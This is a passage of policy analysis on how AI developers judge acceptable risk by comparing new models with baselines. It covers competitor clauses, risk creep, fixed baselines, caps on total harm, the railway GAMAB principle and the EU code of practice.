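Commercial pressure makes these mistakes more likely to favour weaker safeguards, because a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to believe that its rival is capable and careless. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's may limit the damage only slightly. Suppose several developers each block 95% of harmful requests and one competitor blocks only 50%. The others could drop to 55% and still be stronger than that competitor, but they would let through nine times as many harmful requests as before. Only the separate condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it depends on the three uncertain judgments.

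The argument is most convincing when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can test the model's abilities and users can run it without the developer's monitoring. A company that wants to rely on a closed model's weakness has far less evidence.

### How small increases add up

Even accurate comparisons can allow risk to grow without limit if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose every new model is 10% riskier than the last and developers consider that acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 times its starting level, and after twenty it is 6.7 times that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues point out that it can also happen across companies. If five companies make two such releases each, risk across the industry also grows to 2.6 times its starting level, although no company has added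 more than 21%.

Increases in risk that are too small for a weak test to detect can compound. If a test can detect only differences above 20%, a developer might find no difference between each model and its predecessor ten times in a row while the risk rises to as much as six times its original level.

A fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from accumulating without limit across releases. If each release is 10% riskier than the last and the limit is 50% above the starting risk, the fourth release passes at 46% above it, but the fifth fails at 61%. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

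A fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate over time. By 2030, nobody will be able to observe a world with only the tools of 2021, and other changes, such as better screening of DNA orders, will have altered the risk. Even if a trial denied AI to a control group, its members would have learned from AI before the trial began. A fixed baseline can also prevent a release that adds very little risk, because other developers' releases have already raised the risk by the permitted amount.

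A less rigid solution is to compare each model with the last one the developer fully assessed. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. Suppose that "significantly" meant 25% and each model were 10% more capable than the one before. The third release after an analysis would be 33% more capable than the analysed model and would trigger a new analysis. If Anthropic compared each model only with the previous release, it would never have to do a new analysis. This rule guarantees another assessment, but it does not limit how high the assessed risk can be.

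A cap on total harm limits how much repeated increases can add up to. If the initial harm is $100 million a year and the cap is $200 million, seven successive increases of 10% are allowed and the eighth is not. But applying the cap requires an absolute estimate of harm, because if the initial harm is actually $150 million, only three increases are allowed. When several companies contribute to the total, someone also has to measure it and divide up the remaining allowance, which is hard to do without a regulator. US nuclear regulators have a simpler task under Regulatory Guide 1.174, because each plant has its own total and a single licensed operator responsible for it.

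### The railway principle and the EU code

A rule that compares a new system with an existing one can be demanding if it specifies a good reference. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. "Globally" refers to overall risk, so a new signalling system could make one type of accident more likely if it reduced others by at least as much.

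GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas an AI company's competitor clause compares it with the least careful operator. GAMAB also allows no overall increase in risk, so a succession of systems cannot produce risk creep, except through errors in measurement. When a safer system becomes the state of the art, later systems have to match it. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

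But GAMAB does not require anyone to show separately that the existing system is safe enough. That may be reasonable for railways, where decades of accident records show how much risk passengers have been accepting. It is harder to defend for a technology whose worst accidents have not yet happened. The principle also limits the risk of each system but not the number of systems. Ten new lines, each as safe and as busy as an existing line, will together have ten times as many accidents as that line.

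The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses comparison mainly to save work. A developer can do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer, for example by omitting evaluations by outside experts. The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison.

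| | Reference | Must the reference's own risk be acceptable? | Permitted increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway principle | The existing state of the art | The principle does not test this | None overall |
| EU code | A model that the developer knows well | Yes | None that matters for safety |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A rival's model with weaker safeguards | No | None that is "meaningful" |

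Developers rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to meet the EU code's conditions, so the reference will usually be one of their own models or an open-weight one. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let developers judge security risks from theft relative to open models, but it is less clear whether they may use competitors' models to judge safety risks. Comparing with open models makes sense for theft, because thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download a better one.

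The code requires the reference model's risk to be acceptable, so it combines a comparison with an absolute judgment. The developer makes that judgment once and can then reuse it for later models, which saves effort but also means that any mistake affects those models too. If the reference model's true risk is ten times higher than its developer believed, a later model can be just as dangerous and still pass the comparison.
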